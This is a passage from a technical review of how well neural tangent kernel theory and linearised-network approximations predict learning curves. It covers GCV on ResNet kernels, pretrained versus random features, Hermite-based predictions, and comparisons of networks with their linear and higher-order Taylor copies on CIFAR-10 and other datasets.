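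In some tests, the formula takes the regression's measured training error and predicts only how far the test error lies above it. In others, it predicts a whole learning curve from estimates of the eigenvalues and the target's weights, so a mismatch can come from bad estimates as well as from the formula.

### GCV on kernels from image networks

Wei and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on kernels from real networks. They used five image datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), Flowers-102 and Food-101. The kernels were empirical NTKs of ResNets, a family of convolutional image classifiers, ranging from ResNet-18 to ResNet-101 (the number gives the layers). Some networks had random weights, and others were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and given a new random output layer.

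A network that distinguishes 100 classes has 100 outputs, so its full kernel matrix has 100 times as many rows and columns as the matrix for a single output. With a random output layer, however, the kernel is on average the same for every output and zero between different outputs. Wei and colleagues therefore computed one n-by-n kernel matrix from a single output and ran a separate regression for each class. The label was 1 for images in the class and 0 for the rest, shifted to have mean zero, and the total error was the sum of the squared errors over the classes. On this scale, a model that always outputs zero has an error of at most 1. The largest kernel matrix, for Food-101, had 75,750 rows. The feature matrix would have had 44 million columns, one for each parameter of ResNet-101.

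They predicted the test error with generalised cross-validation. Let λ̂_j be the n eigenvalues of K/n, which anyone can compute from the training inputs. The estimate is

GCV = (training error) / [ (1/n) Σ_j δ/(δ + nλ̂_j) ]².

Each term in the sum is the fraction of one component of the training labels that the ridge regression leaves unfitted, so the bracket is the average unfitted fraction. It also estimates δ/(nκ), the factor that links training and test error in the theory. For example, if there are four training examples, K has eigenvalues 10, 2, 1 and 0.5, and δ = 1, the unfitted fractions are 0.09, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.67, and their average is 0.40. The estimated test error is 1/0.40², or about 6.3, times the training error. As δ goes to zero, the training error and the bracket also go to zero, but the estimated test error has a finite limit, so GCV also works for a regression that fits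 its training data exactly.

Over a wide range of training-set sizes and ridges, more than 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the measured test error, in both absolute and relative terms. The predictions were also accurate at the ridge with the lowest test error, where the test error is many times the training error. GCV also predicted test error well for regression on the networks' last-layer activations. These have far fewer features, so those tests covered training sets both smaller and larger than the number of features, p.

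The predictions were nearly perfect when δ was large but diverged slightly when it was small, which is the case that matters for linearised networks. A likely reason is that, with a small ridge, the smallest measured eigenvalues dominate the estimate, and a few modes average out random variation less well than many do.

Wei and colleagues also proved that GCV converges to the true test error if the local Marchenko–Pastur law holds, but this guarantee, too, is weakest when δ is small. Their bound on GCV's error is roughly proportional to √n/δ, so at a fixed δ it gets looser as n grows, whereas the predictions in the experiments tended to improve.

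Nobody can check the law directly on real images, because it involves the unknown eigenvalues of the whole distribution. But it implies that y·(K + δI)⁻¹y depends on n and δ only through κ. When Wei and colleagues plotted this quantity against an estimate of κ, the curves for different n almost coincided.

### Estimates that ignore the target

GCV looks more impressive when compared with the alternatives that Wei and colleagues tested. One was ‖β‖/√n, the length of the fitted coefficient vector divided by the square root of the number of examples. Many classical bounds on test error grow with this ratio. Another was a formula that depends only on the measured eigenvalues and two constants, a signal strength and a noise level. Wei and colleagues fitted these constants to the measured test errors, which gave the formula an advantage that GCV did not have.

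The table shows how strongly each estimate correlated with the measured test error across the combinations of n and ridge. It also shows the data-scaling exponent α for the regression with the best ridge at each n, both as measured and as predicted by GCV.

| Dataset and network | GCV | Eigenvalues only | Coefficient length | Measured α | GCV's α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, random ResNet-18 | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 | 0.166 | 0.192 |
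| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 | 0.162 | 0.182 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet-34 | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Flowers-102, pretrained ResNet-50 | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 | – | – |
| Food-101, pretrained ResNet-101 | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 | 0.099 | 0.085 |

(Flowers-102, with 2,040 images, is too small for an exponent.)

An estimate can correlate perfectly with the test error and still be wrong by a constant factor, so absolute error is a stricter test. GCV does well on both measures, while the other two estimates do poorly even on correlation. GCV is less accurate at predicting the exponent of the learning curve than at predicting individual test errors. The curves it predicted were too steep by 16% on Fashion-MNIST and 12% on CIFAR-10.

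As n grows, the length of the fitted coefficient vector grows faster than √n while the test error falls, so a bound based on this length gets worse as the model gets better. For a nearly noiseless dataset such as CIFAR-10, the minimum-norm solution cannot be longer than the true coefficient vector, so the true vector must be very long. Wei and colleagues suggest treating its length as infinite.

The eigenvalue formula assumes that the target's coefficients have the same typical size in every direction of feature space. If λ_i = i^(−a) and v_i² = i^(−b), this means b = a, because the weight v_i² is λ_i times the squared coefficient. For pretrained ResNet-18 features on CIFAR-10, the fitted values are close (a = 1.27, b = 1.18) and the formula works well. For the random ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST, they are further apart (a = 1.66, b = 1.20) and the formula fails almost completely.

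### The regression against fine-tuning

To check that the regression was accurate enough to be worth predicting, Wei and colleagues compared it with the pretrained network it came from, after fine-tuning the whole network with stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches of examples). On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning gave a classification error of 4.3%, regression on the ResNet-18 kernel gave 6.7%, and linear regression on the last-layer activations gave 14.0%. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34, the errors were 15.9%, 19.0% and 33.9%, respectively. Across the four datasets they compared, kernel regression closed between 66% and 83% of the gap between last-layer regression and fine-tuning. The largest remaining gap was on Food-101, where kernel regression had an error of 21.3% and fine-tuning 15.3%.

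The kernel therefore captures much of what fine-tuning achieves. But the comparison does not measure linearisation error, because the regression was solved exactly while the network was trained step by step. The error rates also count misclassifications, whereas GCV predicts squared error.

### Estimating eigenvalues and alignment

GCV estimates the test error at the current training-set size. Predicting the error for a larger training set requires the eigenvalues λ_i of the whole distribution and the target's weights v_i². The measured eigenvalues λ̂_i approach λ_i slowly as the sample grows, which limits their use as substitutes. In Wei and colleagues' plots for a pretrained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, the measured spectrum kept changing as they added images, and no single sample size was enough to determine the true decay rate.

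Suppose m modes all have a true eigenvalue of 1. In a sample of n examples, the modes' values are never exactly uncorrelated. These accidental correlations affect the kernel matrix, making some combinations of modes appear to vary more than they do and others less. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression* that, for inputs distributed uniformly on a high-dimensional sphere, the nonzero measured eigenvalues fill the range from (1 − √(m/n))² to (1 + √(m/n))².

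| Examples per mode (n/m) | Smallest measured value | Largest measured value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.73 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.21 |

Even with 100 examples per mode, equal eigenvalues appear to differ by up to 50% when measured from a sample, and a real kernel has far more modes than the sample has examples. The many modes ranked far beyond the sample size also raise every measured eigenvalue by about the same amount, which matters most for the smallest ones.

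A kernel matrix computed from 25,000 images has only 25,000 modes. If its eigenvalues are used in the κ equation with no ridge, the equation gives κ = 0 at n = 25,000, as if the regression had learned the entire target. Karkada and colleagues used a matrix of this size with a very small ridge. Their forecasts were good for small training sets but got worse as n approached 25,000. Accurate forecasts therefore need a matrix much larger than the largest training set of interest.

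Wei and colleagues estimated the exponents a and b from totals, which fluctuate less than individual eigenvalues. With no ridge, κ is approximately the harmonic mean of the measured eigenvalues, and in theory it falls as n^(−a), so the slope of this mean against n on logarithmic axes gives a. For b they used y·(K + δI)⁻¹y again. It is roughly the sum of the target's squared feature coefficients over the modes that the regression has learned, so it grows as κ shrinks, at a rate that depends on a and b. The predicted data-scaling exponent is b − 1.

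### Why pretrained features do better

With these estimates, Wei and colleagues could compare the kernels of random and pretrained networks on the same data.

| Dataset and network | Eigenvalue exponent a | Predicted α = b − 1 | Measured α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18, random | 1.657 | 0.195 | 0.166 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18, pretrained | 1.353 | 0.204 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, random | 1.535 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
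| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, pretrained | 1.270 | 0.181 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34, random | 1.482 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34, pretrained | 1.257 | 0.128 | 0.124 |

The predicted exponents are 3% to 17% too high in all six rows, but they rank the kernels correctly and are far closer to the measured exponents than those from the eigenvalue-only formula.

In every pair, the eigenvalues of the pretrained kernel fall more slowly than those of the kernel without pretraining, so the pretrained kernel spreads its variation over more modes. This contradicts the common intuition that pretraining compresses images into a few important dimensions. The slower decay alone would make the regression worse, because it has to divide its n units of learnability among more modes. Pretraining helps because it improves alignment, meaning that more of the target lies in the modes with large eigenvalues,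 which the regression learns from few examples.

The benefit of pretraining depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, the measured exponent rises from 0.059 with the random network's kernel to 0.162 with the pretrained one. At those rates, halving the squared error would take more than 100,000 times as much data with the random network's kernel and about 72 times as much with the pretrained one. On Fashion-MNIST, the exponent rises only from 0.166 to 0.188. Pretraining on ImageNet photographs may help less with small grey pictures of clothing, or the random network's features may already suit the task. The exponents alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

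The fixed-kernel theory takes the pretrained features as given and does not explain how the network learned them.

### Learning curves from raw data statistics

The approaches above all begin with a kernel matrix. Karkada and colleagues instead predict learning curves from the covariance matrix of the images, the mathematical form of the kernel, and the weights of the target on a fixed set of polynomials.

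Hermite polynomials approximate the eigenmodes of a rotation-invariant kernel, and they are uncorrelated with one another when their input is Gaussian. If z is a principal component scaled to variance 1, the first three are 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2. Subtracting 1 gives the last one a mean of zero. For several components, a mode is a product of such polynomials, one for each component. Karkada and colleagues' Hermite eigenstructure ansatz is the claim that real kernels have approximately these modes.

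The same description also gives the eigenvalues. When all inputs have the same length, any rotation-invariant kernel depends only on the inner product of its two inputs, so it can be written as a power series in that inner product. The coefficient of each power gives the degree-dependent constant in the eigenvalues. For a Gaussian kernel of width 4 and a component of variance 1, each extra power of the component divides the eigenvalue by 16.

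Karkada and colleagues proved the approximation for Gaussian data in two limits, one for a Gaussian kernel as its width grows and the other for inner-product kernels whose series coefficients fall quickly. For real images, they treat it as a hypothesis to test.

The target's weights take more work to estimate. On exactly Gaussian data, each weight would be the average product of the labels and a polynomial. Real images are not exactly Gaussian, so the polynomials overlap, and simple averaging counts some of the target twice. Karkada and colleagues evaluated 30,000 polynomials on 80,000 labelled images. Working from low degree to high, they removed each polynomial's overlap with the earlier ones and measured the weights on what remained. In the formula, they treated the part of the labels that the polynomials did not explain as noise. For kernels whose eigenvalues fall slowly, they added the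 sum of the omitted eigenvalues to the ridge, since a long tail of small eigenvalues acts like a ridge.

Karkada and colleagues tested the predictions on CIFAR-5m (more than five million synthetic images that imitate CIFAR-10), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet-32 (ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels). They used the Gaussian kernel, the Laplace kernel (which has a sharp peak where its two inputs coincide) and the infinite-width NTK of a fully connected network. Some targets were polynomials or random functions with known weights, and others were real two-way classifications, such as vehicles versus animals or even versus odd digits. The predicted curves followed the measured ones closely for each kernel. For the polynomial targets, the formulas also predicted the actual number of examples needed to bring the squared error down to 0.5, whereas many theories predict only how that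 number scales. Karkada and colleagues plot the predicted and measured curves but do not report an average error.

The prediction combines several approximations whose errors could cancel, so a good match does not show that each one is accurate. Karkada and colleagues therefore also compared the predicted eigenvalues and eigenmodes directly with those of the kernel matrix. They judge that the test-error formula is usually not the main source of error. The approximation of the modes fails more easily, and they document three ways this can happen.

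- **A narrow kernel.** If a Gaussian kernel is narrow compared with the spread of the data, high powers are no longer much smaller than low ones. On synthetic data whose largest component had a variance of 0.83, the predicted eigenvalues failed once the width fell to about 1.
- **Data dominated by a few directions.** The power series is valid only for inputs of similar length, and lengths are similar when many components contribute. Karkada and colleagues measure this with an effective dimension, (Σ γ_i)²/Σ γ_i², where γ_i is the variance of component i. A value of about 20 was usually enough for the Laplace kernel. The Gaussian kernel worked at low values too, because it has no sharp peak.
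- **Data far from Gaussian.** Agreement worsened from CIFAR-10 to SVHN to MNIST, and was poor on a table of mushroom attributes. The theory therefore works better on the more complex image datasets than on the simpler ones.

The second problem affects ordinary images such as those in CIFAR-5m, which has an effective dimension of only about 9 without preprocessing. For the Laplace kernel and the NTK, Karkada and colleagues first evened out the variances of the components and scaled every image to the same length. Without the scaling, the Laplace predictions on real targets were no longer accurate. The NTK, the kernel of most interest for neural networks, was especially sensitive to low effective dimension. Their NTK results therefore apply to preprocessed images.

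Weights measured on 80,000 labelled images can support predictions only for training sets up to about that size, and finding the complete set of weights is as hard as learning the task itself. For a real classification task, the method can therefore explain a learning curve within the range of the available labels, but it does not replace collecting more data. The target's weights need to be measured only once for all rotation-invariant kernels, which is a practical advantage over diagonalising a kernel matrix.

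### Earlier tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Before these studies, researchers mostly tested the slope of the learning curve. *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (Spigler, Geiger and Wyart, 2020) ran kernel regression on two-class versions of MNIST (odd against even digits) and CIFAR-10 (two groups of five classes). The squared error fell as a power of the number of training examples n, with an exponent of about 0.4 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, and the Gaussian and Laplace kernels gave nearly the same values. To predict these exponents, the paper diagonalised the kernel matrix of a large sample and added up the target's weight beyond the n-th eigenvector, which gave 0.36 for MNIST and 0.07 for CIFAR-10. Over a hundredfold increase in data, the measured CIFAR-10 exponent of 0.1 cuts the error by 37%, while the predicted 0.07 cuts it by 28%.

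Their measurements also ruled out two standard assumptions about the target. If it were only continuous with bounded slope, the guaranteed exponent would be one divided by the number of pixel values, or about 0.001 for MNIST. If it were smooth enough to have a coefficient vector of finite length, the exponent would be at least 0.5. The measured exponents lie between these values, which agrees with later evidence that the true coefficient vector has effectively infinite length. Spigler and colleagues explained why the exponents are not tiny by measuring how quickly the distance between neighbouring images shrinks as the dataset grows. By that measure, MNIST has about 15 dimensions and CIFAR-10 about 35, compared with 784 and 3,072 pixel values.

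Cui and colleagues tested the prediction that label noise changes the slope of the learning curve. They added Gaussian noise to the labels of MNIST, a Fashion-MNIST task (T-shirts against coats), and a table of 21,263 superconducting materials, for which the regression predicted critical temperature. They estimated the exponents a and b from the kernel matrix and the labels, without fitting the learning curves. With no ridge, a single curve for Fashion-MNIST showed the excess error falling at the predicted noiseless rate and then levelling off. With a tuned ridge, the error on MNIST with noisy labels appeared to fall at the slower noisy rate.

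These datasets follow power laws only approximately, so the estimates of a and b depend somewhat on the range of eigenvalues used for the fit. For the superconductors, the fitted exponents imply a slope of 0.25 without noise and 0.20 with it, which were too close for Cui and colleagues to tell which one the measured curve followed.

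## Networks trained beside their linearised copies

The formulas describe kernel regression on real images well, but that does not show that a network trains like a regression. To measure the linearisation error, researchers train a network and its first-order expansion from the same starting weights on the same examples. The best-known of these experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and use image classifiers that are small by today's standards.

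### Close agreement in wide networks

Lee and colleagues, who proved in 2019 that the gap shrinks as a network gets wider, also trained several networks beside their linear copies. Four of the set-ups were:

| Network | Width | Training data | Loss | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 5 hidden layers | 2,048 neurons | 256 CIFAR-10 images, two classes | Squared error | Gradient descent on all examples |
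| Convolutional, 3 hidden layers | 512 channels | 128 CIFAR-10 images, two classes | Squared error | The same, with momentum |
| Fully connected, 2 hidden layers | 2,048 neurons | 50,000 MNIST digits | Cross-entropy | Batches of 64, with momentum |
| Wide residual network | 1,024 channels | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | Squared error | Batches of 8, with momentum |

Convolutional layers have channels where fully connected layers have neurons. Momentum adds part of each step to the next. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classification, and it keeps falling as long as the output for the correct class grows relative to the others. A residual network adds the input of each block of layers to that block's output.

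In all four set-ups, the network and its linearised copy had similar losses and similar outputs on individual images. Lee and colleagues show this mostly in plots and seldom quantify the gap. They also trained 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons each, from different random starts on 128 examples. The average output and the spread between starts followed the linear theory's predictions throughout training.

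They also found that in networks with three hidden layers, the empirical NTK changed during training by an amount that shrank roughly as 1/m, where m is the width. The random difference between a finite network's starting kernel and the infinite-width NTK shrinks more slowly, as 1/√m. At a width of 2,048, ignoring constants, the two quantities are about 0.0005 and 0.02. So a finite network's own starting kernel should predict its training better than the infinite-width kernel does, and in the experiments it did.

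Late in training, the gap between a network and its linearised copy depends on the loss. With squared error, outputs settle at the labels and the gap stops growing. With cross-entropy, outputs grow without limit, and Lee and colleagues found that a network that had drifted from its copy early on ended up much further away. Wider networks started to drift later.

All these runs used small learning rates, and the two smallest runs used at most 256 images. The residual network, trained on all of CIFAR-10, comes closest to ordinary practice.

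### Finite and infinite networks on CIFAR-10

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) made a much larger comparison in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*. They compared ordinary networks, their linear copies, and exact kernel regression with the infinite-width NTK, using 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images and squared error. The fully connected network had three layers of 2,048 neurons. The convolutional network had eight layers of 512 channels, and its last layer either read the activations at every image position ("flat") or averaged them over all positions first ("pooled"). The basic recipe used gradient descent on small batches (100 images for the fully connected network, 40 for the convolutional ones), with a small constant learning rate and no weight decay (a penalty on the size of the weights).

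They ran each network in two parameterisations. The standard one stores each weight directly, while the NTK parameterisation stores a number of order 1 and multiplies it by a factor proportional to 1/√m. Both can represent the same functions, but the relative speeds at which gradient descent changes the layers differ between them.

The table gives test accuracy in percent. "Centred" means the starting output has been subtracted, so the model begins as the zero function.

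| Network | Ordinary | Linear copy | Ordinary, centred | Linear copy, centred | Infinite-width NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, standard | 48 | 43 | 53 | 51 | 58 |
| Fully connected, NTK | 46 | 49 | 52 | 52 | 58 |
| Flat convolutional, standard | 57 | 52 | 61 | 61 | 67 |
| Flat convolutional, NTK | 61 | 56 | 58 | 59 | 67 |
| Pooled convolutional, both | 80–81 | about 70 | 81–82 | – | 77 |

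Without centring, the network and its copy differ by 2 to 5 points in the first four rows, and the fully connected copy does better than the network in one parameterisation and worse in the other. With centring, the gap is below 2 points in all four rows. So the random starting function seems to cause much of the gap, although the centred networks could also use higher learning rates than their copies.

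The infinite-width kernel beats every individual fully connected or flat network in the table by 5 to 15 points, but linearity explains little of this advantage. When the researchers averaged the outputs of 64 linear copies with different random starts, accuracy rose to 58% for the fully connected network and about 65% for the flat one, close to the kernel's. Averaging the real fully connected networks also matched the kernel. A formula based on the infinite-width kernel therefore predicts the average over many networks better than it predicts any one of them.

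### The pooled network and slow training

The pooled network is the only one in the table that clearly beats the kernel, and its linear copy does worst relative to its network. Even after more than 10 million steps, with various learning rates and penalties, the copy never reached 90% accuracy on its own training images. Lee and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning. Pooling multiplies the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue by the number of pixels (1,024 for CIFAR-10), so the slowest modes need about 1,024 times as many steps. Single-precision arithmetic adds to the problem, because rounding errors exceed the smallest eigenvalues of pooled kernels once there are about 10,000 examples.

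Optimisation error probably explains most of the copy's shortfall of about 10 points, since exact regression with the infinite-width kernel reaches 77% accuracy. This estimate is rough because the infinite-width kernel is not the copy's own kernel. Evening out the correlations between neighbouring pixels before training raised the kernel's accuracy to 83%, within 1 or 2 points of the network's.

These results seem at odds with the 2019 run, in which a wide residual network that also used average pooling stayed close to its linearised copy on the same images. The difference may arise because the 2019 curves cover the part of training driven mainly by the large eigenvalues, before the slow modes matter.

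### What ordinary tuning changes

The basic training procedure leaves out techniques that most practitioners use. In 2020, Lee and colleagues added them one at a time and found that large learning rates and weight decay each break the correspondence with the kernel, even in wide networks.

Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas ridge regression with the NTK pulls them towards their starting values, so the two penalties favour different solutions. Weight decay alone usually raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points. Weight decay and early stopping together raised the accuracy of the flat network in the NTK parameterisation from 61% to 76%, 9 points above the infinite-width kernel. The fully connected networks stayed below the kernel even after tuning.

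When an image shifts, the activations of a convolutional layer shift with it, which should help a network recognise objects wherever they appear. In the infinite-width limit, the flat network provably gets no benefit from this property. When the researchers shifted the test images, the wide flat network's accuracy fell as fast as a fully connected network's, while the accuracy of a narrower flat network with 128 channels and weight decay fell much less.

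### Adding higher-order terms

If curvature causes the linearisation error, keeping more terms of the Taylor expansion should reduce it. Bai, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Taylorized Training*, tested this. Write Δ for the change in the parameters and let g(r) = f(x; θ₀ + rΔ), the network's output when the parameters have moved a fraction r of the way. The expansion of order k is

f⁽ᵏ⁾(x) = g(0) + g′(0) + g″(0)/2 + … + g⁽ᵏ⁾(0)/k!

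With k = 1, the expansion is the linearised network. Each higher order adds further interactions between parameters. In the two-parameter network a·max(0, x + b) from the first section, the second-order expansion includes the product Δa·Δb, which the linearised network omits. The expansion therefore equals the real network for inputs above −1, but it cannot move the hinge at any order. At x = −2, the network's initial output and all its parameter derivatives are zero, so the expansion outputs 0 however the parameters change.

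Bai and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10: two four-layer convolutional networks with pooling, with 128 and 512 channels, and two 16-layer residual networks. To make training realistic, they used cross-entropy loss, the standard parameterisation, and randomly cropped and flipped images. They started with the largest learning rate at which the full network trained stably and later divided it by ten twice. The expansions of order 1 to 4 used the same starting weights, learning-rate schedule and random batches as the full networks.

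The full networks reached 81.6% to 91.7% test accuracy, while their linear copies reached 40% to 55%, typically 30 to 40 points lower. Fourth-order expansions came within 10 points of the convolutional networks and 13 points of the residual ones. For the smaller convolutional network, the researchers also measured the cosine similarity between the changes in the network's test outputs and the changes in each expansion's, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. It stayed above 0.8 throughout training for the third- and fourth-order expansions.

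They also proved that for a wide two-layer network of width m, the error of the order-k expansion shrinks as m^(−k/2). Ignoring constants, a width of 10,000 gives an error of 0.01 for the linearised network and 0.0001 for the second-order one. The experiments use networks of practical size, where no theorem guarantees that a higher order helps once the parameters have moved far from their initial values.

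The linear copies in this study were at a disadvantage because they had to use a learning rate chosen for the full network, and because all the convolutional models had pooling, which slows linearised training. Their 40% to 55% results therefore show how badly linearisation fails under a realistic training recipe, but are weak evidence of what the same regression would achieve if solved exactly. The test-error formulas also do not apply to the higher-order expansions, because training them is no longer linear regression.

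### Tasks on which the linear copy wins

The studies above used ordinary object classes as labels. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard kept the images but changed the labels. They computed the eigenmodes of a network's starting NTK on CIFAR-10 images and turned each mode into a two-class task, labelling each image by the sign of the mode's value on that image. Regression theory predicts that tasks from modes with smaller eigenvalues are harder to learn.

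A fully connected network, a small convolutional network called LeNet, and a ResNet-18 were each trained beside a linear copy. Training used stochastic gradient descent with momentum on a logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy) for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data. Accuracy fell as the eigenvalue got smaller, both for the real networks and for their linear copies. ResNet-18 also took longer to fit the later modes and moved its weights further.

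The starting kernel ranked the tasks correctly but did not predict how well the networks would do. The linear copies were much more accurate than the networks on these tasks. On the 400th mode, where guessing gives about 50% test accuracy, the copy of ResNet-18 reached 92.8% and the network reached 64.7%.

In another set of tasks, where each label depended on which side of a plane the input lay, the networks instead beat their copies by a wide margin. The kernel again predicted which planes would be easier for convolutional networks to learn. On real CIFAR-10 labels, with the ten classes merged into two groups, some networks also beat their copies, mostly on larger training sets.

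### Why the real network did worse

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain both results by how the kernel changes during training. They track the alignment of a function f with the kernel, the average of f(x)K(x, x′)f(x′) over pairs of inputs. For an eigenmode of the starting kernel, alignment with that kernel equals the mode's eigenvalue.

Training LeNet to predict the 500th mode increased that mode's alignment far more than any other's. All the alignments rose, because the derivatives got larger overall, but their relative order hardly changed. Apart from this overall growth, the kernel had aligned with the labels along essentially one direction.

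A small model shows how gradient descent can do this. Let f = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, where all four parameters start at 0.1 and the inputs x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated. The kernel is (a₁² + b₁²)x₁x₁′ + (a₂² + b₂²)x₂x₂′, so both coefficients start at 0.02. If the labels equal x₁, training raises a₁ and b₁ to 1 and shrinks a₂ and b₂ towards 0. The first coefficient therefore grows a hundredfold to 2, and the second falls towards 0. Because each parameter multiplies another, learning a direction makes the kernel more sensitive in that direction.

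This speeds up training because errors shrink faster in modes with larger eigenvalues. In the experiments, the real networks reached near-zero training loss much sooner than their linearised copies.

The kernel turns towards the labels of the training examples, and that direction may not predict new ones. If the training labels in the small model followed x₂ by chance, the kernel would grow along x₂ instead. For the 400th mode, the starting kernel already contained the right function as one of its own modes, so changing the kernel could help only a little and could do much more harm.

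Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built another linear model from the kernel of the trained ResNet-18 to separate the effect of the kernel from that of the training process. It fitted the training labels much faster than the copy built at the start, but reached only 57.8% accuracy on test images. Models built from kernels taken after only a few epochs were already much less accurate than that copy.

These tasks show that feature learning can hurt performance, and that the sign of the linearisation error depends on the target. They would be misleading as an estimate of typical performance, because each is made from the starting kernel's own modes and few real problems look like that.

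### Feature learning without better predictions

In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They distinguish how much a network's features change from how useful the change is. They measure usefulness as the test error of regression with the network's NTK minus the network's own test error. One of their measures of the amount of change is 1 minus the similarity between the kernels before and after training, where identical kernels have similarity 1.

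They then trained networks on real labels and on randomly shuffled ones. Nothing learned from shuffled labels can help on new data, so a measure of useful feature learning should distinguish the two cases. The change in the kernel did not distinguish them for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

Networks outperform their kernels by orders of magnitude on staircase functions, an artificial family of targets built up in steps, once there are about 1,000 examples. For a fully connected network trained on these functions, the kernel change differed between real and shuffled labels from about 3,000 examples on. But when the researchers multiplied the network's output by 100, which makes training lazier, this difference disappeared and the test error hardly changed.

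Measures based on the network's activations did little better. A four-layer network trained on 20,000 examples had a test loss of 0.0000002 with real staircase labels and 6.4 with shuffled ones, yet its last layer looked more like textbook feature learning with the shuffled labels.

Göring and colleagues accept that learned features can be valuable, and their own staircase results are a strong example. Their evidence concerns measures of feature learning, such as change in the kernel. A large change means that the linearised network no longer describes the real one, but it can't be used to tell which of the two will predict better.

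### Width and depth together

*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) also questions whether wide networks in the lazy regime keep their features fixed. The experiment trained a network with two hidden layers and ReLU activations, max(0, z), on a sample of text. At a width of 10,000, no single neuron's activation in the last hidden layer moved by more than about 0.1, but the vector of all the layer's activations moved a distance of 4.9. At a width of 30,000, the corresponding figures were 0.14 and 10.6.

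They conclude that a wide layer can change substantially even though each neuron barely does. This is correct, but the kernel can still stay nearly constant. If 10,000 activations of size 1 each move by 0.01, the layer's activation vector moves a distance of 1, which is 1% of its length of 100. The kernel averages over neurons, so it reflects only this small relative change. Lazy theory predicts that single neurons move less as width grows, but in these measurements they moved 44% more when the width tripled. Two widths are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

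Adding layers can also make the linearised model give nearly the same prediction for every new input. St-Arnaud and colleagues study the infinite-width NTK of a ReLU network, scaled so that each input has kernel value 1 with itself. They show that, for inputs of equal length, the kernel value for every pair of different inputs approaches 1/4 as depth grows. With this limiting kernel and no ridge, the prediction for any new input is the sum of the training labels divided by n + 3, where n is the number of training examples. For 100 examples, this is 97% of the average label.

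Their remedy is to limit the depth according to how close together the training inputs lie, and to keep the predictions stable by stopping training well before the mode with the smallest eigenvalue has converged. Both results assume a width far greater than the depth. The researchers cite earlier work showing that when depth is large relative to width, the starting kernel varies widely from one random start to the next, and an infinite-width formula then describes any single network poorly.

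### When the approximation lasts

The linear approximation holds as long as the parameters stay close enough to their initial values that the network's derivatives with respect to them barely change. Three conditions help, and ordinary training meets some of them better than others.

**Early training.** Every network starts out equal to its linear copy, so the approximation stays accurate for a while under almost any training recipe. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, the linear copy of a four-layer network struggled to get beyond the first phase of training, and the two had visibly diverged within 20 epochs. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues saw the kernel adapt to the labels within a few epochs. Ordinary runs last far longer, 160 or 200 epochs in Bai and colleagues' case, and people want to predict the error at the end.

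Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues cite earlier work in which linearising a network after some training gave much smaller errors than linearising it at the start. In their own test on the 400th mode, the model built from the final kernel came within 7 points of the network, while the model built from the initial kernel was off by 28. These later linearisations cannot forecast the run, however, because the network must first be at least partly trained.

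**Small learning rates.** Lee and colleagues' 2019 theorem requires a learning rate below 2/(λ₁ + λₙ), where λ₁ and λₙ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the kernel on the training set. Since λₙ is usually tiny, this limit is just under 2/λ₁, the rate above which the linear copy diverges. A real network can train at somewhat higher rates because it can move to a region of lower curvature, and its kernel changes as it does so. In the 2020 comparison, such rates raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points for the fully connected and pooled networks and by 5 for the flat network in the standard parameterisation. Practitioners training from scratch generally choose large initial rates for that reason, so they break this condition more deliberately than the others.

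The networks that stayed close to their linearised copies in 2019 were wide, with 512 to 2,048 channels or neurons per layer. These widths are not unusual, but most of those runs used few training examples, and the width needed grows with the training set. Whether a network stays close to its copy also depends on the scale of its output. Simon and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden neurons to learn a target made of three neurons. When they multiplied the network's output by 30, the weights hardly moved although the loss fell. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with the directions of the three target neurons.

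### Fine-tuning language models

These conditions look most natural in fine-tuning, because it usually involves a low learning rate and fairly few steps. Simon and colleagues cite Malladi and colleagues (2023) and Ren and Sutherland (2025) as evidence for near-linear fine-tuning of language models.

The mechanism that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe gives a reason to expect this. Pretraining raises the kernel's alignment with the pretraining target. A linear model can fit a well-aligned target with a small change in its weights, which keeps the terms neglected by the linear approximation small. Fine-tuning should therefore stay close to linear on a task that resembles the pretraining task, but this benefit does not extend to a task unlike anything in pretraining. The results on pretrained ResNets in the previous section are consistent with this argument, since regression on the pretrained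 kernel closed most of the gap to full fine-tuning.

For language models, then, the linear picture has its best support in the last and cheapest stage of training.

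## Test error as the training set grows

Several studies vary the training-set size n by a factor of 100 or more to test whether the gap in test error between a network and its linearised copy stays fixed or widens with more data. They compare data-scaling exponents, the α in a test error that falls as n^(−α).

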